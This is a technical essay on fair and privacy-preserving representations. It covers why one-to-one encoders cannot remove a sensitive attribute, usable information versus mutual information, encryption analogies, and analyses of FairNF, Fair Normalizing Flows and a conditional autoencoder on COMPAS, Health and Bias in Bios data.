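A failed attempt to recover the input is weak evidence that an encoder has lost information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes an attack, weaker than SIPIT, that searches for each token by adjusting a continuous vector and chooses a real token only at the end. On ten-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, the attack recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with its standard settings. Doubling the maximum number of search steps and testing up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5%. The hidden states contained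 the whole prompt in both cases, and SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in a direct comparison.

The errors were mostly common words such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits, which are more likely to identify someone, were easier to recover. The attacker can also tell which recoveries have failed, because a wrong token does not reproduce the observed state.

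When X is a prompt and Z is its hidden state, I(Z;S) = I(X;S) therefore holds for a sensitive attribute S. If the wording of a message gives clues to the writer's sex or ethnicity, the hidden state contains the same clues. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's next-token probabilities, so publishing those at full precision would not remove the information about S either.

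Adding noise breaks the equality, but useful protection is hard to get this way. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) tested 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise on hidden states, and none gave both moderate usefulness and moderate privacy.

### Text embeddings

Many organisations store a text embedding, a single vector that represents a whole passage, instead of the passage. If the embedding is the last-token state of a decoder-only model, the proof applies directly. But many embedding models read text in both directions, and Słowikowski and Majewski say it is an open question whether such models are one-to-one.

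Reconstruction attacks give some evidence about these other models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained a model to reconstruct short texts from commercial embeddings. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and leading or trailing spaces. They caution that these figures are not recovery rates for sensitive attributes. Still, an attacker who has the exact text can infer anything about S that the text reveals.

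Predicting S may also be easier than recovering the text. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that all the reconstruction attacks it reviews need access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. An attacker who wants only S can train on embeddings of people whose S is known, without seeing any text. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which text embeddings exposed sensitive attributes. Unless a producer can show that an embedding merges texts with different shares of S, it is safest to assume that the embedding reveals as much about S as the text does.

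### Whether fewer dimensions guarantee a loss

Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, argues that reducing the dimension alone guarantees privacy. Samuelson, an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, proposes an encoder that reduces each record to a few numbers, and calls the result irreversibly anonymised. The central theorem is correct: a continuous function from an open set in D dimensions to fewer than D dimensions cannot be one-to-one. An open set contains a small ball around each of its points, so the theorem requires data that can vary slightly in every direction.

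Samuelson then applies the theorem to discrete data, which it does not cover because they contain no open set. The single-number coding of the four districts is a counterexample. A counting argument works better but proves less. In one of Samuelson's tests, the encoder turns a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, or 6,272 bits, into two 32-bit numbers. It must give some of the 2⁶²⁷² possible pixel patterns the same code, but almost all possible patterns look like random static and never occur as data. The dataset, MNIST, has only 70,000 images, and 64 bits are more than enough to give each its own code.

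An encoder that loses information about X may still keep all the information about S. For example, replacing streets with districts loses detail about X but may lose nothing about S. The number of dimensions kept does not determine how much information about S is lost. If X has two features, one whose mean shifts with S and one that is independent noise, keeping only the first leaves I(Z;S) equal to I(X;S), while keeping only the second reduces I(Z;S) to zero.

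Samuelson's experiments illustrate the difference. A decoder trained to reconstruct the original records did no better than a baseline that ignored the encoding, on any of eight datasets. But an attacker could predict whether a handwritten digit was odd with an accuracy 35 percentage points above the baseline, and whether a picture showed an upper-body garment with an accuracy 40 points above it. Both attributes follow from the label that the encoder had learned to preserve, and Samuelson accepts that a representation can reveal S when S is correlated with the task.

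The attacker had no statistically significant advantage on the other six datasets, including two with loan and credit card records. This is only weak evidence that the sensitive attribute was removed, because the attacker was scored on plain accuracy rather than balanced accuracy.

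## How a map can hide an attribute without removing it

A one-to-one encoder can't lower the accuracy of the best possible attacker. But real attackers have limited data, computing time and choice of models, and the encoder can rearrange information about the attribute so that they fail to find it.

### Reordering the districts

Suppose the producer places the four districts on a line, and the attacker can choose only one cut-off, guessing one group below it and the other above it. In the order a, b, c, d, the cut-off between b and c is right 80% of the time. In the order b, d, a, c, all three cut-offs are right only 60% of the time. For example, 35% of the people with S = 1 and 15% of the people with S = 0 are to the left of the cut-off between b and d, so its accuracy is ½ + ½ (0.35 − 0.15) = 60%.

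No other order is worse for this attacker, because a cut-off can always isolate the district at the end of the line, and isolating any single district gives an accuracy of at least 60%.

An attacker who uses a table to look up the more likely group for each code is still right 80% of the time. Changing the order only changes the codes, so I(Z;S) is still 0.325 bits.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure of information that depends on what the attacker can do. It starts from a set V of allowed predictors. Each predictor f takes a value z and returns a probability f[z](s) for every value s of the attribute. The uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in V is

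H_V(S|Z) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[Z](S)]

The logarithm penalises a predictor for giving a low probability to the value that turns out to be true. H_V(S) is the same minimum when the predictors receive no input. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z)

Xu and colleagues require that the predictors in V be able to ignore their input, so that seeing Z can never make the best prediction worse. Usable information is therefore never negative, and it is zero when Z and S are independent. If V contains every predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V is smaller but still contains every constant prediction, usable information is at most the mutual information.

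The table shows how the two orders affect attackers with different numbers of cut-offs. Each attacker can assign any probability to each segment of the line. With three cut-offs, every district has its own segment, so the attacker is equivalent to a lookup table.

| Attacker | Accuracy, order a, b, c, d | Usable information, in bits | Accuracy, order b, d, a, c | Usable information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
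| One cut-off | 80% | 0.278 | 60% | 0.039 |
| Two cut-offs | 80% | 0.301 | 70% | 0.177 |
| Three cut-offs | 80% | 0.325 | 80% | 0.325 |

Usable information can change even though mutual information doesn't, because the proof that mutual information stays the same uses the encoder's inverse g, which the attacker may not be able to apply. Any predictor f that works on X also works on Z if the attacker computes f(g(z)). The attacker may lose information if V, the set of predictors available to them, contains f but not its combination with g, and loses none if V contains all such combinations. For example, an invertible linear encoder hides nothing from logistic regression, because new weights can cancel the encoder's effect.

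A map can also increase usable information. If the districts start in the order b, d, a, c, the map to the order a, b, c, d raises the usable information for one cut-off from 0.039 to 0.278 bits. Usable information therefore violates the data processing inequality, and Xu and colleagues consider this violation an advantage. Much of machine learning consists of computing features that make a label easier to predict, even though these features have no more mutual information with the label than the raw data.

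One map can even make S harder to predict while making the target Y easier to predict. Suppose Y = 1 in districts b and d and Y = 0 in a and c. In the order a, b, c, d, the best single cut-off predicts Y with 75% accuracy. In the order b, d, a, c, it predicts Y perfectly, while its accuracy for S falls from 80% to 60%. A producer who tested only single cut-offs could easily believe that the encoder had separated Y from S.

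### Encryption as an extreme case

RSA, a widely used encryption method, shows how large the gap between mutual and usable information can be. Its public key is an exponent e and a number n that is the product of two secret primes. Encryption turns a message m, written as a number below n, into the remainder when mᵉ is divided by n. This map is one-to-one, and anyone who can factor n can invert it, but nobody has published a practical way to factor a large enough n on an ordinary computer.

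Xu and colleagues point out that, because encryption is invertible, an encrypted text has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text. But ordinary language-processing models can use almost none of that information until the text is decrypted.

This protection works only if there are many possible messages. Take n = 33 and e = 3, and code districts a, b, c and d as 2, 3, 4 and 5. Encryption turns these codes into 8, 27, 31 and 26. Even if n were too large to factor, an attacker with the public key could encrypt all four codes and compare the results with the encrypted data. An attacker without the key could learn the same lookup table from a few residents whose S is known. In practice, RSA software adds random padding to the message, which prevents both attacks. The holder of the private key can still recover the message exactly, so the padding doesn't reduce the mutual information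 either.

A one-way permutation is a general version of the same idea. It is a one-to-one map on n-bit strings that is easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can invert, except with negligible probability. Soltanalian (2026), in *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World*, uses a one-way permutation f to compare two ways of giving a user the same information. The user receives either a random n-bit string X or f(X), and must then say whether the number of ones in a randomly chosen set of X's bits is odd or even. If X is 1011 and the chosen positions are the second and third, the bits are 0 and 1, so the answer is odd.

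If S is the answer to this question, X and f(X) each determine S completely, so each has one bit of mutual information with S (unless the chosen set is empty). A user with X can find the answer by counting. Soltanalian proves that every efficient algorithm given f(X) is wrong almost half the time, averaged over the possible questions. The proof uses a theorem by Goldreich and Levin, who showed that an algorithm that predicted these answers noticeably better than chance could be turned into one that inverts f.

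The result assumes that one-way permutations exist, which nobody has proved. It also holds only on average over many questions, so a one-way permutation can still expose a particular attribute. For example, let f copy the first half of its input and apply another one-way permutation to the second half. Then f is still hard to invert, but anyone can read an attribute stored in the first bit.

### Observers with limited computing time

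Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure the information in data for an observer with a fixed amount of computing time. Among all programs that run within this time and assign probabilities to the data, they choose the one that minimises

(length of the program) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where P(X) is the probability that the program assigns to the data. The first term, at this minimum, is the *epiplexity*: the structure that the observer can learn. The second is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is what still looks random to that observer.

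A one-to-one map can increase the sum of the two terms by at most the length of a program for its inverse plus a constant, provided that the observer has enough extra time to run this program. Hiding data from the observer therefore requires an inverse whose program is long or slow to run.

One-way permutations are slow to invert. In ordinary information theory, the entropy of a pair does not depend on which variable comes first: H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y). Finzi and colleagues prove that this symmetry fails for efficient observers when X is a uniformly random string and Y is the result of applying a one-way permutation to X. The total is larger when Y comes first, by an amount that grows faster than the logarithm of the string's length. Since X and Y have the same distribution, the whole difference comes from the difficulty of predicting X from Y, even though Y determines X.

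They also tested this on neural networks, using rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells according to each cell's neighbours. Mathematicians believe rule 30 is hard to run backwards. A transformer learned to predict the result of eight updates from the starting row as well as theory allows. When it had to model the two rows in the opposite order, it persistently fell short of the theoretical limit. Rule 30 occasionally sends two rows to the same result, but this can't explain the shortfall, because the limit for the pair of rows is the same in both orders.

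In another of their experiments, the researchers trained language models to predict the result of 48 updates under three rules. The models quickly learned the first rule, which has a simple inverse, and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, they improved slowly for as long as the researchers kept adding computing power. An attacker who stopped early could easily mistake slow progress like that on rule 54 for the lack of progress seen on rule 30.

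Usable information is the more direct measure for a producer because it concerns a chosen attribute. Epiplexity describes the data as a whole and does not distinguish structure related to S from other structure.

### A trained encoder has no hardness proof

Cryptographers choose functions that can be inverted only by solving a problem that many experts have tried and failed to solve. Training a fair encoder involves no such choice, because gradient descent only finds weights that do well on a loss function. A cipher could not replace the encoder, because it would also hide Y from everybody without the key, and a fair encoder has to leave Y easy to predict.

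Normalizing flows are especially poor at hiding information because engineers design them to be invertible in practice as well as in theory. An attacker who has the weights can run the flow backwards to recover X, then infer the sensitive attribute from X.

Even well-studied problems can become easier. In September 2026, Eric Lu factored an 862-bit RSA challenge number, as Cook (2026) reported in *New RSA number factored*. Sixteen days later, Weis (2026) used the AI model Claude to factor an 896-bit one, as described in *RSA-896*. Both numbers are far below the recommended minimum of 2,048 bits. A producer can replace a weak encryption key for future data but cannot recall a representation that other people have already copied. Obfuscation therefore has to withstand future attackers for as long as S remains sensitive.

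### FairNF

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows*, built an encoder called FairNF from two invertible networks. The producer first selects one group as the "pivot". The first flow, f_p, trains only on the pivot group and learns to turn its data into a simple distribution, such as the standard normal. The second flow, f_all, trains on everyone and learns to turn the whole population's data into the same simple distribution. The encoder runs the second flow forwards and the first one backwards:

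x̂ = f_p⁻¹(f_all(x))

The map is meant to translate every person's data into the pivot group's feature space. f_all produces standard normal values, and f_p⁻¹ turns such values into data that resemble the pivot group, so the encoded population as a whole should look like the pivot group.

Training minimises

L = γ(L_p + L_all) + L_y

L_p and L_all are the usual losses for normalizing flows, which are low when a flow gives its training data a high probability. Each adjusts only its own flow. L_y is the loss of a model that predicts Y from x̂, and it adjusts both that model and the two flows. The constant γ sets the balance between resembling the pivot group and predicting Y. None of the three losses measures how well an attacker can predict S.

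Once trained, FairNF uses the same two flows for everyone and doesn't need a person's S as input. It is therefore a single one-to-one map, which leaves I(X;S) and the statistical distance D unchanged. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that "a bijection cannot remove information about s". They recommend the method because it helps in practice "by obfuscating the difference" between the pivot group and the whole population.

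An example with one feature shows why making everyone resemble the pivot group is not enough to remove S. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 for the pivot group (S = 0) and uniform between 1 and 2 for an equally large group with S = 1. If both flows are increasing and perfectly trained, the chain reduces to x̂ = x/2. The whole population is now uniform between 0 and 1, as the pivot group was before. But everyone with S = 0 is below 0.5 and everyone with S = 1 is above it, so a single cut-off still identifies each person's group.

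A flow on a single feature can only preserve or reverse the order of the values, so it cannot hide anything from an attacker who uses a single cut-off. With two or more features, a flow can wind the groups around each other, which makes them harder for a simple attacker to tell apart.

### The COMPAS results

Cerrato and colleagues tested FairNF on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants that journalists released while investigating automated risk scores. S was whether a defendant was black or white, and Y was the risk score. The researchers trained three kinds of attacker to predict S, first from the original data and then from FairNF's output.

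The reported AUC is the probability that an attacker gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The last column of the table shows how much of each attacker's margin above 0.5 remained after encoding.

| Attacker | AUC on original data | AUC on FairNF output | Share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.595 ± 0.014 | 0.546 ± 0.024 | 48% |
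| Random forest | 0.584 ± 0.012 | 0.552 ± 0.010 | 62% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.591 ± 0.016 | 0.567 ± 0.013 | 74% |

All three scores fell, but even on the original data the best attacker scored less than 0.1 above chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about data that strongly reveal S. The score of the multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, fell by only 0.024, not much more than it varied between runs.

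The linear model lost the most and the neural network the least, as one would expect if FairNF had mainly made the relationship with S less linear, but three attackers are too few to establish this. The paper also reports how far each attacker's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the larger group. These figures add no independent evidence, because they equal the AUC minus 0.5 in every case, and their error margins are the same as the AUC's.

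The theorem supports a stronger conclusion than the experiment does. An attacker who has FairNF's weights can invert the chain and apply the original linear model, which restores the AUC to 0.595, apart from any numerical error.

Cerrato and colleagues also compared the fairness of rankings. One of their measures takes pairs of people from different groups and compares how accurately a ranking orders them when the person who should rank higher is from one group and when that person is from the other. On COMPAS, the difference in accuracy was 0.066 with FairNF and between 0.074 and 0.089 with three other methods. The improvement is small given error margins of up to 0.047, and it concerns one ranking model's decisions. It doesn't measure how much information about S remains for other users.

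### Groups that interleave without mixing

The same paper illustrates FairNF with two artificial groups with two features, drawn from different normal distributions. In a plot of the original data, the groups form separate clouds. After encoding, the clouds overlap heavily, which Cerrato and colleagues take to mean that the groups are harder to tell apart.

By the Jacobian argument, a one-to-one map preserves the ratio between the two groups' densities at every point. So if the groups were almost separate before the map was applied, the new cloud must consist of regions that each belong almost entirely to one group. These regions can be so thin and close together that the groups look mixed in a plot.

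In a simpler example, let X be uniform between 0 and 1, with S = 1 when X is at least 0.5. The encoder cuts each half into 500 strips of width 0.001 and interleaves them, like a perfect shuffle of a deck of cards, to produce Z. The strips then alternate between S = 0 and S = 1. A plot of Z would show two groups spread evenly over the same range, but S can still be determined from whether the third decimal digit of Z is even or odd, so I(Z;S) is still 1 bit.

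An attacker can score badly on these strips for three different reasons:

- **The attacker's model is too restricted.** The best single cut-off is right 100% of the time on X but only 50.1% of the time on the strips. More data would not help. A model that could test whether the third decimal is odd would be right every time.
- **The attacker has too few samples.** Suppose the attacker guesses that each person has the same S as the most similar person in a labelled sample. This method can learn any pattern of strips, but with 100 labelled people it is right only about half of the time. With 1,000 it is right 62% of the time, with 10,000 95%, and with 100,000 99.5%. On the original X, 100 labelled people are already enough for 99.5%.
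- **Numerical error has destroyed information.** If the producer keeps only two decimal places and drops the rest, each published value covers ten strips, five from each group. I(Z;S) falls from 1 bit to zero, and no attacker can do better than chance.

An attacker may fail to recover an attribute because its model is too inflexible, because it has too little data, or because the information has been removed. The producer can first give the attacker a more flexible model and then more data. If either raises the score, the earlier failure was due to the attacker. With a flow, the producer can also invert the published values at their published precision and give the recovered data to an attacker that succeeded on the original data X. If the attacker's score returns to its original level, the encoder had only hidden the information. If the recovered data are inaccurate and the score remains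 low, rounding may have removed some of it.

A more flexible model can also do worse, because it may overfit a small sample. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in estimating usable information from N people. This limit typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but it is loose for small samples. With 10,000 people and predictors whose probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, one of its two terms is 0.33 bits (at 90% confidence), as much as all the information about S in the district example.

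### When obfuscation is enough

Obfuscation can be enough when the producer knows what kind of model people will use and has no reason to expect a deliberate attack. In *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, Zhao, Chi and colleagues define an attacker's advantage relative to a class of models as the largest difference between the groups in how often a model from that class guesses S = 1. This is also the largest demographic parity gap that a decision rule from the same class can produce.

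Suppose a bank approves everyone on one side of a single cut-off. Its approval rates in the two groups can differ by up to 60 percentage points in the order a, b, c, d, but by at most 20 in the order b, d, a, c. The second order does protect against careless use, even though the producer has removed no information.

The protection lasts only as long as the bank uses a single cut-off. If it switches to a decision tree with three cut-offs to predict defaults better, the gap could again reach 60 points, even if the bank does not intend to discriminate. A producer who relies on obfuscation therefore needs some control over the models that users train, for instance through a contract or by running the models and releasing only their decisions.

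Obfuscation is not enough to protect S from someone who wants to learn it and has the means to try. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a customer who shares a purchase history with an advertising service but wants to keep their age private. The service may know the ages of many other customers, which it can use as labels, and it can train any model it likes for as long as it keeps the data. Anyone who downloads a public representation can do the same.

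Protection in these cases has to come from the conditional entropy H(S|Z). Zhao and colleagues prove that any attacker who sees only Z is wrong with probability at least

H(S|Z) / (2 log₂(6/H(S|Z)))

if the encoder is optimal for their training objective, although the proof does not depend on how the producer found the encoder. In the district example, H(S|Z) is 0.675 bits, so every attacker is wrong at least 10.7% of the time. The best one is in fact wrong 20% of the time. They add that an encoder can never lower this limit, but a one-to-one encoder doesn't raise it either.

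An encoder must discard information to raise the limit. Cerrato and colleagues planned an extension of FairNF that would confine the information about S to a few dimensions, which the producer could then leave out.

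## Encoders that are invertible only when the attribute is known

A producer can build an encoder entirely from invertible networks and still bring I(Z;S) down to zero. Balunović and colleagues aim for this in Fair Normalizing Flows by training a separate flow for each group. The flow f₀ encodes people with S = 0, the flow f₁ encodes people with S = 1, and the producer publishes

z = f_s(x)

This does not contradict the invariance result, which requires the encoder to be the same function for everyone. Someone who knows both z and s can choose the right inverse and recover x, so the map from (x, s) to (z, s) is one-to-one. But the producer publishes only z. Two people from different groups can have different x and the same z, and then z doesn't reveal which group either of them belongs to. FairNF, from Cerrato and colleagues, cannot give the same z to two people with different x, because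 it uses one invertible map for everyone.

The Jacobian proof fails because f₀ and f₁ have different Jacobians, so they don't cancel from the ratio of the two groups' densities. Suppose that X is uniform between 0 and 1 when S = 0 and uniform between 0 and 2 when S = 1. At x = 0.5 the densities are 1 and 0.5, and with groups of equal size the best attacker is right 75% of the time. If f₀ leaves x unchanged and f₁ halves it, both groups become uniform between 0 and 1, and no attacker can be right more than 50% of the time. Here z is each person's percentile within their group. Percentiles also make any other single continuous feature independent of S.

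### An example with a change of sign

Balunović (2022), in *Encoding Sensitive Data with Guarantees*, illustrates the idea with two features, x₁ and x₂. One group consists of two normal clusters in the top half of the plane, and the other of two normal clusters in the bottom half. The target Y is 1 if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The encoder is

z = (−1)^a x

where a is the sensitive attribute. It leaves the group with a = 0 in place and reverses both signs for the group with a = 1, which moves the bottom clusters on top of the other two. A person at (2, 3) with a = 0 and a person at (−2, −3) with a = 1 both receive z = (2, 3). If the groups are mirror images of each other through the origin, Z is independent of a.

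A user can still predict the target because reversing both signs doesn't change whether they match. Almost every encoded point has a positive second coordinate, so a user who predicts Y = 1 whenever the first coordinate is positive will be right nearly every time.

### Training the two flows

Real groups are rarely mirror images of each other, so the producer has to learn f₀ and f₁. The producer first estimates the density of X in each group. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of Z in each group at any point, and these two densities determine the best attacker's guesses. The producer can't do this calculation with an ordinary network, because many inputs may lead to the same z and the producer would have to find them all.

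The natural quantity to minimise would be the statistical distance D, but the best attacker switches abruptly from one guess to the other, which makes D unsuitable for gradient descent. Balunović and colleagues minimise a smooth substitute together with a prediction loss:

L = γ(L₀ + L₁) + (1 − γ)L_y

L₀ = E[log p_Z(z|0) − log p_Z(z|1)], averaged over people with S = 0

L₁ = E[log p_Z(z|1) − log p_Z(z|0)], averaged over people with S = 1

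L_y is the loss of a classifier that predicts Y from z, and γ sets the balance. To compute L₀, the producer encodes a person with f₀, then applies the inverse of f₁ to the result to find how probable the same z would be in the other group. The sum L₀ + L₁ is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, Pinsker's inequality implies that D is at most half the square root of L₀ + L₁, so if the sum is 0.04, D is at most 0.1.

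### Matching categories by probability

Flows need continuous data. For categorical data, Balunović and colleagues prove that D is smallest when the encoder sorts the values of X by their probability in each group and gives values with the same rank the same code. This is because D is half the sum of |P(z|S=1) − P(z|S=0)| over all codes z. If one code pairs the more probable of two values in the first group with the less probable of two values in the second, and another code pairs the remaining two, swapping the partners never increases this sum.

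In the district example, the order from most to least probable is a, b, c, d for people with S = 1 and d, c, b, a for people with S = 0. The rule therefore reverses the order for one group.

| Code z | District if S = 1 | District if S = 0 | P(z given S=1) | P(z given S=0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | b | c | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | c | b | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | d | a | 0.05 | 0.05 |

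The last two columns are equal, so Z is independent of S. I(Z;S) falls from 0.325 bits to zero, and the best attacker's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. However, the user loses more than the information about S, because Z carries only 1 of the original 2 bits about the district. Someone who sees code 1 knows only that the person lives in a or d, with equal probability, and the other codes are ambiguous in the same way.

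The match is exact only because the groups have the same four probabilities in a different order. If people with S = 0 were spread evenly over the districts, every matching would pair each of 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05 with 0.25, so D would always be 0.3. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) handles such cases with random maps, which may send people with the same x to different codes. The codes of both groups can then follow exactly the same distribution, but people in the same group with different x may share a code, so even someone who knows S cannot always recover x.

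### Matching people with different labels

The sorting rule does not use the target Y. Suppose Y = 1 in districts b and d and Y = 0 in a and c, so the district determines Y. The rule matches a with d and b with c. Every code then covers equal numbers of people with Y = 1 and Y = 0, so the code no longer helps the user predict Y.

Balunović and colleagues address this with a second matching, which splits the values by predicted label and then sorts within each part. In this example, it matches a with c and b with d. They also let the producer choose randomly between the two matchings, with a probability that sets the balance between fairness and accuracy. The table compares the options, with the codes for S = 1 unchanged.

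| Encoding | D | Best attacker's accuracy | Accuracy on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original districts | 0.6 | 80% | 100% |
| Sort within each label | 0.2 | 60% | 100% |
| Choose either matching with equal probability | 0.1 | 55% | 75% |
| Sort all districts together | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Sorting within labels removes two thirds of the statistical distance without reducing accuracy. No encoder could remove more while keeping Y perfectly predictable, because 40% of one group and 60% of the other have Y = 1, so a perfect prediction of Y helps distinguish the groups. The last row shows a worse trade-off. With these rates, the limit that Zhao and Gordon proved would allow up to 90% accuracy under exact parity.

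To inspect the matches, the producer can run a person's data through their own group's flow and then backwards through the other group's flow, which gives that person's counterpart in the other group. Balunović and colleagues use these counterparts to interpret what the encoder has learned. If a person and their counterpart differ in ways that matter for Y, matching them will make predictions of Y less accurate.

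### Results on health records

In one test on the Health dataset, where S recorded whether a patient was over or under 60, Fair Normalizing Flows reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08 with a 3.9% drop in accuracy. That is a large improvement for a modest loss of accuracy, given how closely age is related to illness. However, the gap concerns only one classifier's decisions.

In a transfer experiment, Balunović and colleagues learned a representation of patients and then used it for tasks that the encoder was not trained on. They reported the statistical distance D, which limits how well any classifier can predict the sensitive attribute. D fell from 0.99 to 0.31, which reduces the best attacker's balanced accuracy from 99.5% to 65.5% if the density estimates are right. A classifier trained on the fair representation predicted the condition group MSC2a3 with 73.8% accuracy.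 For another group, METAB3, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 73.1%. The representation was still useful for new tasks, but a distance of 0.31 is well short of independence.

### Dependence on the attribute and on density estimates

The producer must know S for every person, including those whose data is encoded after training. Some producers don't record the attribute or may not be allowed to. If a person's recorded S is wrong, their data goes through the wrong flow, and the calculated densities no longer describe that person's z.

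The guarantee also depends on how well the producer has estimated the density of X in each group, as Balunović acknowledges. Balunović and colleagues prove a limit on the damage, which follows from the triangle inequality. Each flow is one-to-one, so it preserves the statistical distance between its group's true distribution and the estimated one. If these distances are e₀ and e₁, then

true D ≤ estimated D + e₀ + e₁

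With an estimated D of 0.10 and an error of 0.05 in each group, the true D could be as high as 0.20. But nobody knows the errors, e₀ and e₁. Jovanović and colleagues object that a producer can bound them with confidence only under restrictive assumptions, such as a limit on how quickly the density can change. The guarantee is still more informative than the score of an adversary used in training, but it depends on error bounds that the producer cannot fully check.

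Because the encoder takes S as an input, errors of this kind can raise I(Z;S) above I(X;S). For example, if x has the same distribution in two groups and the encoder adds 10 to x in only one of them, Z can reveal S even though X contained no information about it.

The danger is greatest when the producer aligns only part of the two distributions. *LEACE* (2023) includes a linear method, Oracle LEACE, that uses S to make the smallest edit after which no feature is correlated with S. For two groups, this shifts both means to the overall mean. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extended the idea to covariances with QLEACE, which applies a different affine map to each class. They tested it on images, with the pictured object's category as the attribute to erase.

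The edit made the category harder for a small feedforward network to learn, as intended. Difficulty, measured as the area under the learning curve as the training set grows, rose from 7.14 to 11.41. For ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network, it fell from 5.09 to 1.67, so the edited images were much easier to classify than the originals. Quirke and Belrose call this *backfiring*. Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so the original images all fit inside the same box. Each class's map turns that box into a differently slanted shape, and a sufficiently flexible network can learn to recognise the shapes. The original images already identified their category almost perfectly, so the edit mainly increased usable information.

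Fair Normalizing Flows compares estimates of the two groups' whole densities instead of their means and covariances. If both estimates miss a sharp boundary in the data, the training objective does not penalize misalignment between the two groups' boundaries.

### What someone learns from x and z together

Even when Z is exactly independent of S, publishing Z can reveal S to someone who already knows x. They can compute f₀(x) and f₁(x) and see which one equals z. This identifies S unless the two maps agree at x.

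In the district example the maps differ everywhere. A bank that has an applicant's address in district a and receives code 1 knows that S = 1, and code 4 would mean S = 0. The address alone gives the bank 0.325 bits about S on average, and the code alone gives none, but together they give the full bit:

I(X,Z;S) = I(X;S) + I(Z;S|X) = 0.325 + 0.675 = 1

The bank doesn't need the producer's table. A few customers whose district, code and S are all known would be enough to reconstruct it.

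The producer can't solve this by making the maps differ for only a few people. Let B be any set of inputs and q the share of people with S = 0 at whose x the maps differ. The share of people with S = 1 whose z falls in f₁(B) is P(B|S=1). Someone with S = 0 can have a z in f₁(B) only if their x is in B or the maps differ at their x, so at most P(B|S=0) + q of that group do. The gap between the groups on f₁(B) is therefore at least P(B|S=1) − P(B|S=0) − q. Choosing the B that maximizes P(B|S=1) − P(B|S=0) shows that the encoder can lower D by at most q. Exchanging the groups shows that it can also lower D by at most the share of people with S = 1 for whom the maps differ. To bring D from 0.6 to zero, the maps must differ for at least 60% of each group.

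This does less harm when x already predicts S well. If x determines S, a person who knows x learns nothing more about S from z. The risk is greatest when x is only weakly related to S and many users hold x, because the published code then gives them most of the information about S that x lacks. A producer in that position might do better with an encoder that never reads S, because then I(Z;S|X) = 0.

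### An encoder that sees only x

Simai and colleagues propose such an encoder for the representations that language models compute. The encoder e receives only x and returns z = e(x). A decoder d then receives z and the attribute and tries to rebuild x. Training minimises

L = E‖x − d(z, s)‖² + λ · HSIC(Z, S)

The first term favours a z that keeps whatever the decoder cannot get from s, and the second pushes Z towards independence from S. The producer needs to know S for the people in the training data but not for people who arrive later.

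Their theorem describes the ideal outcome. Suppose that a one-to-one function produces x from S and some remaining content U, and that U is independent of S. If Z is independent of S and the decoder rebuilds x exactly, then

I(X;Z) = H(X|S) = H(U)

and no other encoder without added noise can be independent of S and keep more information about X.

The proof is short for discrete data. Since Z depends only on X, adding S to X gives no further information about Z, so I(X;Z) = I(X,S;Z). The chain rule splits this into I(Z;S), which is zero, and I(X;Z|S), which equals H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S). Exact reconstruction makes the last term zero. For a fixed value of S, the function from U to X is one-to-one, so H(X|S) = H(U). *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* had already proved the same upper bound, H(X|S). It also showed that using a separate bijection for each group reaches this bound when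 the groups have no value of X in common and their probabilities are the same up to order.

In this ideal case, the encoder is one-to-one within each group but maps people from different groups to the same representation, as Fair Normalizing Flows does. It does not need S as an input because x is assumed to be a one-to-one function of U and S, so x determines S.

The districts don't satisfy that assumption, since each contains people from both groups. An encoder whose only input is the district can still make z independent of S by merging a with d and b with c, but then z and S together do not determine the district. A resident with S = 1 and the merged code for {a, d} lives in a with probability 0.9 and in d with probability 0.1. The encoder keeps 1 bit about the district, well below the ceiling of 1.675 bits.

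The assumption is more realistic for language-model representations. On Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions, a classifier could identify gender from the original representations with at least 99.4% accuracy. It is harder to assume that U and S are independent, because professions differ in their share of women. Simai and colleagues tested the effect of dependence in a simulation where they could adjust how strongly S depended on one of three components of U. Attackers performed at chance at every level of dependence. As the dependence grew, the encoder gradually lost the component tied to S and kept the other two almost intact.

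### Results for the conditional autoencoder

The main comparison was with Obliviator, an earlier method with two versions, one of which uses profession labels. The table gives approximate accuracies on Bias in Bios at similar levels of gender leakage. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time.

| Language model | Gender accuracy after encoding | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
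|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
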